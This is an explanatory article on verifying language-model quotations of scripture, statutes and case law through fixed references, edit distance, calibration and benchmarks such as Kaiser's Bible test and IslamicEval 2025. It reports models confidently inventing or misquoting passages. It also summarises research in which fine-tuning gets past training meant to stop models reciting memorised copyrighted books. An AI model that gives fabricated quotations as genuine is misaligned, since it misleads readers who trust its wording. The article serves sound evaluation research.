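# Checking AI quotations against texts with fixed references: scripture, statutes, case law and standards

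## How a fixed reference lets a quotation be checked

In scripture, statutes, court reports and technical standards, every passage has a fixed label, unlike in most writing. A reader who sees "Jesus wept" labelled John 11:35 can turn to chapter 11, verse 35 of the Gospel of John and check whether the words are there. A computer program that holds the text can do the same in a fraction of a second. These labels now also help people check quotations from language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and write their answers by repeating that prediction. A language model can produce a verse or a legal citation that is right in form but wrong in content, and looking up the label is often the quickest way to find out.

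### Addresses and editions

A passage's address is its fixed label. In the Bible, this is a book, a chapter and a verse. The chapter and verse numbers were added long after the text was written. Stephen Langton, later archbishop of Canterbury, devised the present chapter divisions in the early thirteenth century. The Paris printer Robert Estienne numbered the verses of the New Testament in 1551 and the Old Testament in 1553, to make the texts easier to cite and compare.

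The Qur'an has 114 chapters, called suras. A reference gives the sura and then the verse, so 2:282 is verse 282 of the second sura. That sura has 286 verses, so there is no verse 2:287.

A statute's fixed reference is the name of the law with a section or article number. For example, 17 U.S.C. § 107 means section 107 of title 17 of the United States Code, which covers fair use of copyrighted works.

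American court decisions are cited by their location in printed books. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citations* page gives the pattern as volume, reporter and page, as in 372 U.S. 335. A reporter is a series of volumes that prints the opinions of certain courts in date order, and the page is where the opinion begins. Lawyers who quote particular words add a second page number, the pinpoint citation. For example, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes the phrase "an abuse of the adversary system" from Mata v. Avianca, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461. The opinion starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement's third series, and the phrase is on page 461.

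Checking a quotation requires both its address and its edition, meaning one particular wording of the text, but writers often give only the address. Matthew 5:4 reads "Blessed are they that mourn: for they shall be comforted" in the King James Version and "Blessed are those who mourn, for they shall be comforted" in the World English Bible. Each quotation is correct only for its own edition. With statutes, the edition is usually a date, because a legislature can amend a section without changing its number. Standards bodies may instead keep a requirement the same but give it a new clause number.

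### The check, step by step

A program first converts the reference to a standard form, because a writer may have put Jn 11:35, John 11.35 or John xi. 35. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* does this for American cases, then searches the roughly 18 million citations in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Given "576 US 644", it corrects the abbreviation to "576 U.S. 644" and returns Obergefell v. Hodges, the decision that established a right to same-sex marriage.

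Next the program looks up the address in the edition. Free Law Project's service reports a success for 576 U.S. 644 and a failure for 1 U.S. 200, where no case begins. It rejects "33 Umbrella 422" because there is no reporter called Umbrella. Sometimes an address matches more than one case. The abbreviation in "1 H. 150" could stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of those have a case at that volume and page. Two short decisions can also have the same address because they share a printed page.

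A failed lookup proves more for some texts than for others. A given printing of the King James Version is complete, so a verse missing from it does not exist in that edition. A database of court decisions is never quite complete. When the service returns "not found", the case may be invented or may simply be missing from CourtListener, and somebody should look elsewhere before accusing anyone. The service does not cover statutes. For those, the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends comparing what the AI wrote, by hand, with the current text on the official website.

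The third step is normalisation, which removes differences that should not count. *GutenOCR* (2026), a paper on software that reads text from page images, describes a light version that converts characters to a standard encoding, trims spaces from the ends and reduces every run of spaces to one. Many programs also ignore capitalisation and punctuation. Arabic needs more care, because the same verse can appear with or without the small marks that show vowels and pronunciation. Tanzil, a project that publishes a digital text of the Qur'an, offers one version with minimal marks and another, for searching, with none. A program that compared a fully marked quotation directly with the unmarked text would report an error in nearly every word. Stripping the marks first prevents this, but the program then misses any wrong vowel marks.

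Last comes the comparison. Let $q$ be the quotation, $r$ the passage at the address, and $N$ the normalisation. The strictest test is exact match:

$$
\mathrm{EM}(q,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N(q)=N(r)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Half a verse, faithfully quoted, would fail this, so for partial quotations a program looks for $N(q)$ anywhere inside $N(r)$. Exact match also treats a slipped letter and a wholly different sentence alike. Edit distance tells them apart. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading test for language models, defines it as the smallest number of edits that turns one string of characters into another, where an edit removes a character ("cat" to "ca"), adds one ("cat" to "cats") or substitutes one ("cat" to "cut"). Dividing by the length of the longer string gives the normalised edit distance:

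$$
d(q,r)=\frac{\mathrm{lev}\big(N(q),N(r)\big)}{\max\big(|N(q)|,\,|N(r)|\big)}
$$

Here $\mathrm{lev}$ is the number of edits and the bars stand for length. The result is 0 for identical texts and 1 when nothing the texts share reduces the number of edits. Some authors report $1-d$ as similarity. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific papers, counts edits in whole words and compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, which suits partial quotations.

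### One verse, five citations

John 11:35 in the King James Version reads "Jesus wept." The chapter has 57 verses. Suppose five writers use the verse, or try to, and a program compares what each one wrote with the King James text, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting edits in words.

| What the writer gives | Lookup | Word distance | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jesus wept." (John 11:58) | no such verse | nothing to compare | invented address |
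| "Jesus wept." (Luke 11:35) | verse found | 1.0 | mismatched address |
| "Jesus slept." (John 11:35) | verse found | 0.5 | misquotation |
| "Jesus wept." (John 11:35) | verse found | 0 | none |
| "Jesus wept." (John 11:35), as proof that Jesus mourned over Jerusalem | verse found | 0 | misrepresentation |

John 11:58 is an invented address, meaning that no passage has it, so the lookup alone catches the error. Luke 11:35 is a real verse about light and darkness, but it shares no word with the quotation. A program that then searches the whole edition for "Jesus wept" will find the phrase in John and can report a mismatched address, meaning a real address given for a different passage. Which of these errors occurs depends partly on luck. If the writer had put Mark instead of Luke, the lookup would have failed, because Mark 11 ends at verse 33.

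"Jesus slept" is a misquotation because the words in quotation marks differ from the edition named. It also shows why a small distance is not reassuring. Changing "wept" to "slept" takes two character edits, so the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18, and a program set to accept anything under 0.2 would accept it. The World English Bible's wording of Matthew 5:4 differs from the King James Version's in two words out of ten, a distance of 0.2 in words, although nobody has misquoted anything. The number measures how much of the wording changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change matters and whether the edition was the right one.

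The program can't distinguish the last two rows of the table. In John 11 Jesus weeps at the death of his friend Lazarus, so the verse is not evidence about Jerusalem, but the two quoted words alone don't show this. A reader has to open the chapter and understand the claim to see the problem. A language model can attempt this too, but its judgement then needs checking. Even careful readers can disagree about some cases, such as whether those two words are enough to show that Jesus felt ordinary human grief.

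Liu, Stammbach and Henderson classify citation errors in American case law in nearly the same way. They list citations to cases that do not exist, citations whose volume and page belong to a differently named case, wrong pinpoint pages, altered quotations, and real cases cited for propositions they do not support. A citation database is enough to catch a nonexistent case or a wrong name. The checker needs the opinion itself to catch the other errors, and checking a pinpoint page requires a copy that preserves the printed page breaks, which free databases often leave out.

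A single citation can also contain two errors. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) traces the references in an answer by Fanar, an Arabic chatbot. One of them, to Qur'an 49:13, was correct and apt. Another named verse 2:282 but linked to 65:2. Verse 2:282 concerns testimony in financial dealings and did not support the claim. A program can detect the mismatch between the label and the link, but finding that the verse doesn't support the claim requires reading it.

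### How a check can be wrong

The most common false alarm in checking scripture comes from differences in numbering. In most English Bibles, Malachi ends with chapter 4, which has six verses. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Malachi 4:1* explains that those verses are 3:19–24 in Hebrew, and a note to the English text on Biblia confirms that the Hebrew book has only three chapters. A program that checks against a Hebrew Bible would therefore reject Malachi 4:1 as an invented reference, and one that uses the King James Version would reject Malachi 3:19. The writer's language does not settle which numbering to use, since some English Catholic versions, including the New American Bible, follow the Hebrew.

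Numbering differences are easier to notice in Malachi, where the lookup fails, than in 1 Chronicles, where it can return the wrong passage. Hebrew Bibles put the verses that Christian translations number 6:1–15 at the end of chapter 5, so 1 Chronicles 6:2 exists in both but refers to verses fifteen apart. A correct quotation can then appear to have the wrong address. Jewish editions also count the headings of many psalms as verses or parts of verses, while Christian editions leave them unnumbered. Some verses appear in the main text of one translation but not another. The King James Version includes Acts 8:37, for example, but most modern translations move it to a footnote because scholars regard it as a later addition. The usual remedy is to use a table to convert one numbering into another before the lookup.

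Numbers are even less settled for hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, which Muslim scholars gathered into several large collections. Sunnah.com explains on its *About Us* page that English and Arabic numbers disagree because translators sometimes split one report into two or joined two into one, and then renumbered. The site prints a reference number in bold once its staff have checked it against a known edition, and warns that the others may be inexact. IslamQA, a site that answers religious questions, lists the printing whose numbers it follows for each collection, but tells readers that searching for a few words of the text works better than searching by number.

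When an address fails, searching for the words is a good second test. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical echoes in Cormac McCarthy's novels, verified its King James quotations without addresses, by searching the full text for four-word fragments of each. This method cannot check John 11:35, which has only two words. Very short phrases can also match by chance when their words are common. *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025) deals with rabbinic writings that quote scripture loosely, skipping words and varying the spelling. Its program estimates how likely a short phrase is to be a real quotation by multiplying the probabilities of the separate words, and raises the score if the same verse has turned up just before.

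Exact matching also fails on legitimate changes to a quotation, such as an ellipsis marking omitted words or square brackets around altered ones. A program can split the quotation at each ellipsis, ignore what is in brackets, and require the remaining pieces to appear in the source in the right order. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention a brief, written before language models were in general use, that quoted a court as saying "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings […]". The ellipsis was legitimate, but the court had written "jurisdiction of", and checking the pieces would catch the wrong word. However, this method can pass a quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. In an online copy of *The Bible* in the King James wording, Malachi 4:1 foretells a day of burning "that it shall leave them neither root nor branch". If this is cut to "it shall leave them … root [and] branch", the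 verse means the opposite, but every unbracketed piece still appears in the source in order.

The stored text may be faulty. Tanzil began because many websites carried Qur'an texts with errors. In 2007 its founders searched Google for verse 68:38, which ends in *takhayyarūn*, and the first result ended in *yatakhayyarūn*. A program that checked quotations against that copy would have accepted the error and rejected the true verse. The two words differ by a whole letter in Arabic, so comparing the copy with a correct text would have revealed the error even with the vowel marks removed.

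### Hallucination, retrieval and abstention

When a language model invents an address or misquotes a text in a seemingly confident way, researchers call it a hallucination. The word has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model hallucinates when its output contains a claim that is false according to a stated reference, under a stated rule for settling conflicts between sources. On this view, many disputes about hallucination are about which reference to use. That choice is unusually easy to settle for quotations from texts with fixed addresses, because the edition is the reference. Under this definition, an accurately quoted World English Bible verse counts as an error only if someone has specified the King James Version.

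Models misquote partly for statistical reasons. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that learning to predict the next word produces some false statements even if the training text contains no errors. Models can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from examples. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears often enough in the training text. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of hallucination after this first stage of training is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models seldom get them wrong. The theorem is not about quotations specifically, but by the same reasoning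 one would expect models to quote a frequently repeated verse such as "Jesus wept" more reliably than an obscure subsection of a statute.

These results are for closed-book answering, in which a model answers from what it learned in training, with no source text or search tool. Liu, Gangal and colleagues illustrate it with a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The official record existed, but the model had no access to it. With retrieval, a program searches a collection and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. The model may still not use them. In another of their examples, the retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no capital, but the model answers that its capital is Freedstadt.

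A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Abstention is the only right response to some requests, such as one for the text of John 11:58. This is a trap question, meaning one whose correct answer is that there is no such passage. Abstention seems to be rare when people ask for references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses and found that the models declined in 1.7% of them, while in 55.4% they gave a title that a search of bibliographic databases could not find.

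Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that abstaining earned $t$ points, with $t$ between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ averages $p$ points by guessing, so it should guess only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error and giving nothing for abstaining has the same effect. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

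### Calibration

Such a rule helps only if the model's estimate of $p$ is any good. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of all the quotations it gives with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets 90% right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into $B$ bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|
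$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average confidence and $\bar y_b$ the share that are right. Take a model that quotes 20 verses. It is 90% confident of 12 and gets 9 right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident of the other 8 and gets 6 right, also 75%. The gap is 0.15 in both bins, and

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{12}{20}\times 0.15+\tfrac{8}{20}\times 0.15=0.15
$$

If all 20 answers went into a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the share right 0.75, so the error would shrink to 0.03. The model would be no better, but its overconfidence on some verses would cancel its underconfidence on others. The effect is smaller in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the error for one model, GPT-5.2, changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model nearly always gave confidences such as 90, 95 or 100.

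For this reason some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no bins, and a lower score is better. The 20 verses above score 0.21. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

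A quarter of the questions come close to testing whether a model can quote the text at a given location, for instance by asking for the fifth word of the seventh chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on these questions. They also accounted for most of the test's refusals, the majority of which cited copyright, so a model that declines to quote a text may still be able to recall it.

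## Bible verses: reproducing the exact wording of a named translation

The Bible should be one of the easiest texts for models to quote from memory, because few texts probably appear as often in training data. But there are dozens of English translations, many of them nearly alike, and a request for a verse often means the wording of a particular one, such as the New International Version (NIV), a modern translation last revised in 2011.

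### Kaiser's test

In December 2024 Ben Kaiser tested how well 11 models could reproduce Bible verses without access to the text, and published the results on his blog. He set the temperature to 0, according to a summary of his post, Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024). Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at 0 a model always picks the most probable word.

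| Request | Models that passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Obadiah 1:16 in the NIV | 3 |
| John 3:16 in the NIV | 10 |
| The verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13 in the King James Version, given only that verse's text | 7 |
| Lamentations 3:19–24 in the King James Version | 8 |
| The whole of Romans 6 in the King James Version | 10 |
| The address of the verse about the earth filling with knowledge of God's glory | 11 |

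Three large models, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed all six requests. The effect of size is clearest among Meta's three Llama 3.1 models. The one with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) passed all six requests, the one with 70 billion passed five and the one with 8 billion passed two.

The smallest Llama failed in several ways. When asked for Lamentations 3:19–24, it started at the beginning of the chapter and then switched to a line from Job about flesh clothed with worms. When asked for the verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13, it gave 2 Chronicles 31:2, on King Hezekiah's arrangements for the priests, with the second half garbled. But it reproduced all 23 verses of Romans 6 with changes in only three places, which also counts as a failure under Kaiser's marking.

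These models are now two years old, and the test was small. Only five of its six requests called for quotation. If the passages were a random sample, a model that misquotes 15% of passages would still get all five right with probability $0.85^5$, or about 44%. So the three perfect scores don't show that those models were reliable, although they make a very high error rate unlikely, since a model that misquotes 60% would get all five right only about 1% of the time.

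### "Have drunk" for "drank"

Obadiah is a one-chapter prophetic book that few people quote. In the NIV, verse 1:16 begins "Just as you drank on my holy hill" and is 28 words long. Eight models misquoted it. The table gives each answer's normalised edit distance from the NIV, counted in words.

| Model | What it wrote | Word distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | "have drunk" for "drank" | 0.07 |
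| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | the same, without "Just" | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | the same as the Geminis, with "mountain" for "hill" | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | "have drunk", and "drink and swallow" for "drink and drink" | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "have drunk", "mountain", "swallow", and "shall" for "will" | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | a sentence about the destruction of the city of Tahpanhes | 0.89 |
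| Llama 3.3 70B | the verse before | 0.93 |

Llama 3.1 70B made no other mistake. "Have drunk" and "drank" are both reasonable translations of the same Hebrew verb, and a reader would understand them the same way. The answer is still a misquotation because the request was for the NIV's wording.

The King James Version has "as ye have drunk upon my holy mountain" and, later in the verse, "swallow down". Six of the eight wrong answers contain at least one of these phrases, so the models seem to have mixed translations more often than they invented text. One answer for John 3:16 also seems to mix translations. Llama 3.3 70B wrote "one and only begotten Son", where the NIV has "one and only Son" and the King James Version has "only begotten Son".

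At the bottom of the table, distance doesn't distinguish invented text from a real verse quoted under the wrong reference. The invented sentence about Tahpanhes scores slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B's answer, which is Obadiah 1:15 in the NIV with an extra "For" at the start. A program that searched the whole translation for the words of each answer would match Llama's to verse 15 and report that the reference was wrong, but it would find no match for the Tahpanhes sentence.

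### YouVersion's figures

Bobby Gruenewald, who runs YouVersion, a Bible app with more than a billion downloads, estimates a much higher error rate than Kaiser's results for large models might suggest. Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder* quotes him as saying that the best model, on the most popular translations, misquotes scripture "at least 15% of the time", and "some of them as much as 60%". He said this no later than 22 March 2026, when Australian Prayer Network published a reprint titled *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026).

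The count seems to include very small errors. Christian Today reports that some involve only commas or minor changes of wording, and that Gruenewald thinks these matter because every word and punctuation mark in a translation carries meaning. With a rule that strict, a model can be right about nearly every word and still misquote many verses. If it gets each word wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a verse of $n$ words is

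$$
1-(1-e)^n
$$

If one word in 150 is wrong, about 15% of 25-word verses will be misquoted, and the figure rises to about 60% if one word in 27 is wrong. These estimates are rough because real errors cluster, as the Obadiah answers show. Still, text that misquotes 15% of verses can be text that most readers would consider accurate.

In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, Larry Sanger calls models' Bible quotations "stunningly accurate". The worst errors he had caught were wrong punctuation at the ends of verses and, once, a parenthetical clause left out without an ellipsis. He and Gruenewald may have seen about the same accuracy. But Sanger is giving one user's impression, and a reader who doesn't compare each verse with a printed Bible would probably miss an error like "have drunk".

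YouVersion appears not to have published its method, and Christian Today's article doesn't name the models or give the number of verses. Gruenewald returned to the subject in November 2026 in an interview with Christianity Today, *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026). *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report on the interview, gives no figures but mentions that YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations.

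Without the method, readers can't tell how much of the 15% comes from commas. The choice of verses matters at least as much. An even sample of the Bible's verses, which number about 31,000, would consist mostly of ones people seldom ask for, while a sample weighted by popularity would be full of passages like John 3:16. Gruenewald's "some of them" could refer to weaker models or to less popular translations. It is also unclear whether the models could search the web and which edition the checkers used. The name NIV alone doesn't identify the wording, because Psalm 1:1 begins "Blessed is the man" in the 1984 text and "Blessed is the one" in the 2011 text. The stored copy can also contain punctuation errors. Kaiser's King James text of 2 Chronicles 11:14 lacks the colon that normally ends the verse, so a test that counted punctuation would have penalised a model for including it.

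YouVersion has kept a chatbot out of its app for now. It built a prototype several years ago but didn't trust it to be reliable. The app does use AI to search for suitable verses, but it then shows the Bible text itself.

### Choosing an answer and writing one out

*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French edition of the AI Christian Benchmark, graded 46 models on theology, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. The models scored very highly on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, which only require choosing an answer, and did better than people. People may not be hard to outscore, since churchgoers averaged 51 out of 100 on a different Bible quiz by the polling organisation Lifeway Research, according to Christianity Daily's *Churchgoers Average Just 51 on Biblical Literacy Quiz, Lifeway Research Finds*.

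A model can pass a test of this kind and still misquote. It only has to rate the right answer above three others, and a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Writing out Obadiah 1:16 requires it to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary 28 times in a row. By the formula above, a model that is right about 99% of words would reproduce the verse perfectly only about three times in four. An early slip can also lead to others, because the model chooses each later word partly based on what it has already written.

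Most questions about the Bible's content also have the same answer in every translation. Noah builds the ark in all of them, so a model that has mixed up the wording of five versions of Genesis can still answer correctly. A multiple-choice question that gave Obadiah 1:16 in four translations and asked which was the NIV would test quotation much better, and would probably be much harder.

### How models remember exact wording

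Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the words that came next in the text more probable. Each repetition of a passage adds to this effect, so after enough repetitions the most probable continuation is the passage itself. A model can therefore reproduce a verse even though it normally has no file of its training text to consult. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can extract more training text from a model when the model is larger and when the data contains more copies of the text. Kaiser's results fit both effects. Larger models did better, and nearly all of them reproduced John 3:16, which people quote constantly.

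Repetition helps less when the copies differ. As a simplified picture, suppose that the model's prediction for the next word $w$, given the text so far $c$, is an average over translations $t$:

$$
P(w\mid c)=\sum_t P(t\mid c)\,P(w\mid t,c)
$$

Suppose the model has written "Just as you" and gives a weight of 0.4 to the NIV, which continues "drank", and 0.6 to versions that continue "have drunk". The more probable next word is then "have", so at temperature 0 the model will write it every time, even if it has memorised the NIV perfectly. Naming the NIV in the request should raise its weight to nearly 1, but for a rarely quoted verse the training data may have contained too few labelled copies for the model to connect the label with the wording.

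Nobody has measured these weights for Obadiah, and this account is too simple. After writing "have drunk", a model reproducing another translation would probably have continued to "mountain", but Llama 3.1 70B returned to the NIV's "hill".

A model may also have stored a text that it can't recall when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the source text up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the direction. For example, a model might correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

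The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones but much harder to recall. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except in multiple choice. This is some of the best evidence that recognising an answer and producing it are separate abilities.

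These were short facts, so the percentages may not carry over to whole verses. But Llama 3.3 70B's answer to the Obadiah request looks like a similar failure. The model had evidently stored at least part of the chapter's NIV text, but it gave verse 15 when asked for verse 16. One could test this by giving a model verse 15, asking for the next verse, and comparing its answer with the one it gives when asked for verse 16 by number. Kaiser used both kinds of request, but for different verses and translations, so his results don't show which of the two explanations is right.

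In a study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering let models recover 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Reasoning might also help with verses, since a model could recite a short chapter from the beginning and count to the right verse. It would help less when a model mixes wording from different translations, because the model could mix them in the recitation too.

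### Copyrighted translations

The NIV is under copyright, while the King James Version is in the public domain in most countries. Developers train their models not to recite long passages from copyrighted books, so a model might quote the NIV badly even if it has learned the text.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, showed that such training can hide a great deal of memorised text. They fine-tuned three models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of 81 other books and measured how much of each book they reproduced in matching runs of at least five words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% on average. After fine-tuning on different authors, the models averaged about 49%, and 85–90% in the most extreme cases. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which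 are in the public domain, worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones, but machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning on real books probably restored access to text that the models had already memorised.

Kaiser's results give little sign that the same is true of modern Bible translations. None of the 11 models he tested refused to quote the NIV, and ten of them got John 3:16 exactly right. Filters and training against recitation mainly target long passages, and a 28-word verse is short. The errors in Obadiah also look more like confusion between translations than attempts to avoid reciting the text. Kaiser asked for long passages only from the King James Version, so his test doesn't show whether models would withhold a whole chapter of the NIV.

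Fine-tuning might not correct the wording. A novel usually has one English text, so whatever a model recalls of it is likely to be right. But fine-tuning that made a model more likely to recite the Bible could produce the King James wording as easily as the NIV's. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also uses a far looser measure than exact match. It pools 100 attempts at each passage, and in the tests on different authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Someone who asks for a verse needs the whole verse to be right on the first attempt. A direct test would be to request the same chapters in both translations before and after fine-tuning on public-domain novels. If only the NIV improved, suppression would be the best explanation.

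### Prompting and training models to quote

In 2023, Weller, Marone and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, "according to" prompting, which adds a phrase such as "According to Wikipedia" to a question. They measured how much of the answer appeared word for word in the named source. The phrase increased the overlap for Wikipedia, medical abstracts and the US tax code, and asking models not to draw on a source reduced it. Prompts can therefore affect how closely a model follows text it has memorized.

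In Graham and Noble's ethics tests, the average score rose from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5 when the question specified Christianity. But Kaiser's requests already named the translation, and eight of 11 models still got Obadiah wrong. A prompt can steer a model towards a source, but it can't supply wording that the model never learned or can't tell apart from another translation's.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues introduced Quote-Tuning in 2024. Their program generates several answers to each question, checks how much of each one appears verbatim in a trusted collection of texts, and trains the model to prefer the answers that quote more. This increased verbatim quotation by up to 130% compared with the original models, without making the answers worse.

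Both methods reward text that appears anywhere in the source. If the trusted collection held several Bible translations, an answer that joined half a verse from one to half a verse from another would score almost as well as a faithful quotation, and so would Obadiah 1:15 in reply to a request for 1:16. A developer training a model to quote scripture would have to compare each answer with the requested verse in the named translation. Verse references make this easy to automate, but the developer would need a correct copy of every translation and probably a licence for the modern ones. Gruenewald has said that YouVersion would help AI companies get access to reliable texts if their models could quote the Bible consistently.

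## Qur'an and hadith: finding and correcting false quotations

A Bible quotation can be right in one translation and wrong in another, but this is much less of a problem with the Qur'an, because Muslims regard the Arabic text as the scripture itself and translations only as explanations of it. Most printed copies have the same wording and the same 6,236 verses, although some in North and West Africa follow another traditional reading, with small differences in words and verse numbers. A program can store the whole text in one small file, and an Arabic quotation that isn't in it is almost certainly false.

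Hadith are harder to check. Each report has a text and a chain of narrators, the people who passed it down. Sunni Muslims rely mainly on six collections, and Shia Muslims use others. The same report often appears in several collections with different wording. The first hadith in al-Bukhari's collection says that actions are by "intentions" (*niyyāt*), while Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's version has the singular, "intention" (*niyya*). Both are genuine, so a program that checked quotations against only one version would wrongly report the other as a misquotation.

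Scholars also grade hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, depending on how strong the evidence is that the Prophet said them. A model can therefore quote a hadith exactly from a collection and still attribute to the Prophet something he may never have said.

A failed search for a hadith also proves less than a failed search for a Qur'anic verse, because the hadith may be in a collection that the program lacks. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (Haque and Islam, 2026) describes one dataset that draws on 926 books. Haque and Islam found that researchers have developed most hadith software on a few well-edited collections, and that there is little evidence it works on others.

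### Normalising a verse

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Islam, normalised Arabic by removing vowel marks and the strokes that stretch a word, and by giving the letters alif and ya one form each. Two of these steps change verse 86:5 of the Qur'an, which means "Let man consider what he was created from".

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
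| Fully marked | فَلْيَنظُرِ الْإِنسَانُ مِمَّ خُلِقَ |
| Vowel marks removed | فلينظر الإنسان مم خلق |
| One form of alif | فلينظر الانسان مم خلق |

The result may still not match the stored text. Many copies of the Qur'an use a traditional spelling, the Uthmani script, which writes the long *a* in *insān* ("man") as a small mark above the line instead of a full letter. If a program strips that mark along with the other marks, the word is one letter short. A correct quotation then has an edit distance of 1/21, or about 0.05.

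Normalisation hides errors in vowel marks, which can be serious. The last word of the verse is *khuliqa*, "he was created". With different vowel marks, the same three letters spell *khalaqa*, "he created", which makes the subject the creator instead of the one created.

### IslamicEval 2025

The main test of programs that check such quotations is a competition described in *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025). The organisers put 251 Arabic questions about Islam to six models and asked for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked every passage presented as a verse or hadith and judged whether it was correct. For each false one, they supplied the genuine text, or wrote "wrong" if they could find no valid correction.

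The specialists marked a quotation false if it had a single wrong word or left out part of a verse or hadith. They counted wrong vowel marks as errors, but not missing ones. They ignored verse numbers and the names of collections, so the test measures misquotation but not whether quotations match their references. Only one specialist checked each answer, so some labels may be mistaken.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
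|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| The same, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Every model quoted verses more accurately than hadith. Together they got about 60% of verses and 39% of hadith right. Llama 3.1 8B presented 564 passages as hadith, and three were correct. Retrieval made the fine-tuned Gemma much more accurate, but nearly a fifth of its verses were still wrong.

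These were all small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The comparison between them is also rough, because the models were not given set passages to quote. One that quoted only famous verses would have looked more accurate than one that quoted obscure ones.

One of the competition's two tasks was to find passages of the Qur'an and hadith that answer a question. The other, on false quotations, had three parts. In the first, a program had to find the passages that a model presented as verses or hadith. The organisers scored each character as part of a verse, part of a hadith or neither, and calculated the F1 score for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of what the program marked that was right) and recall (the share of what it should have marked that it found):

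$$
F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

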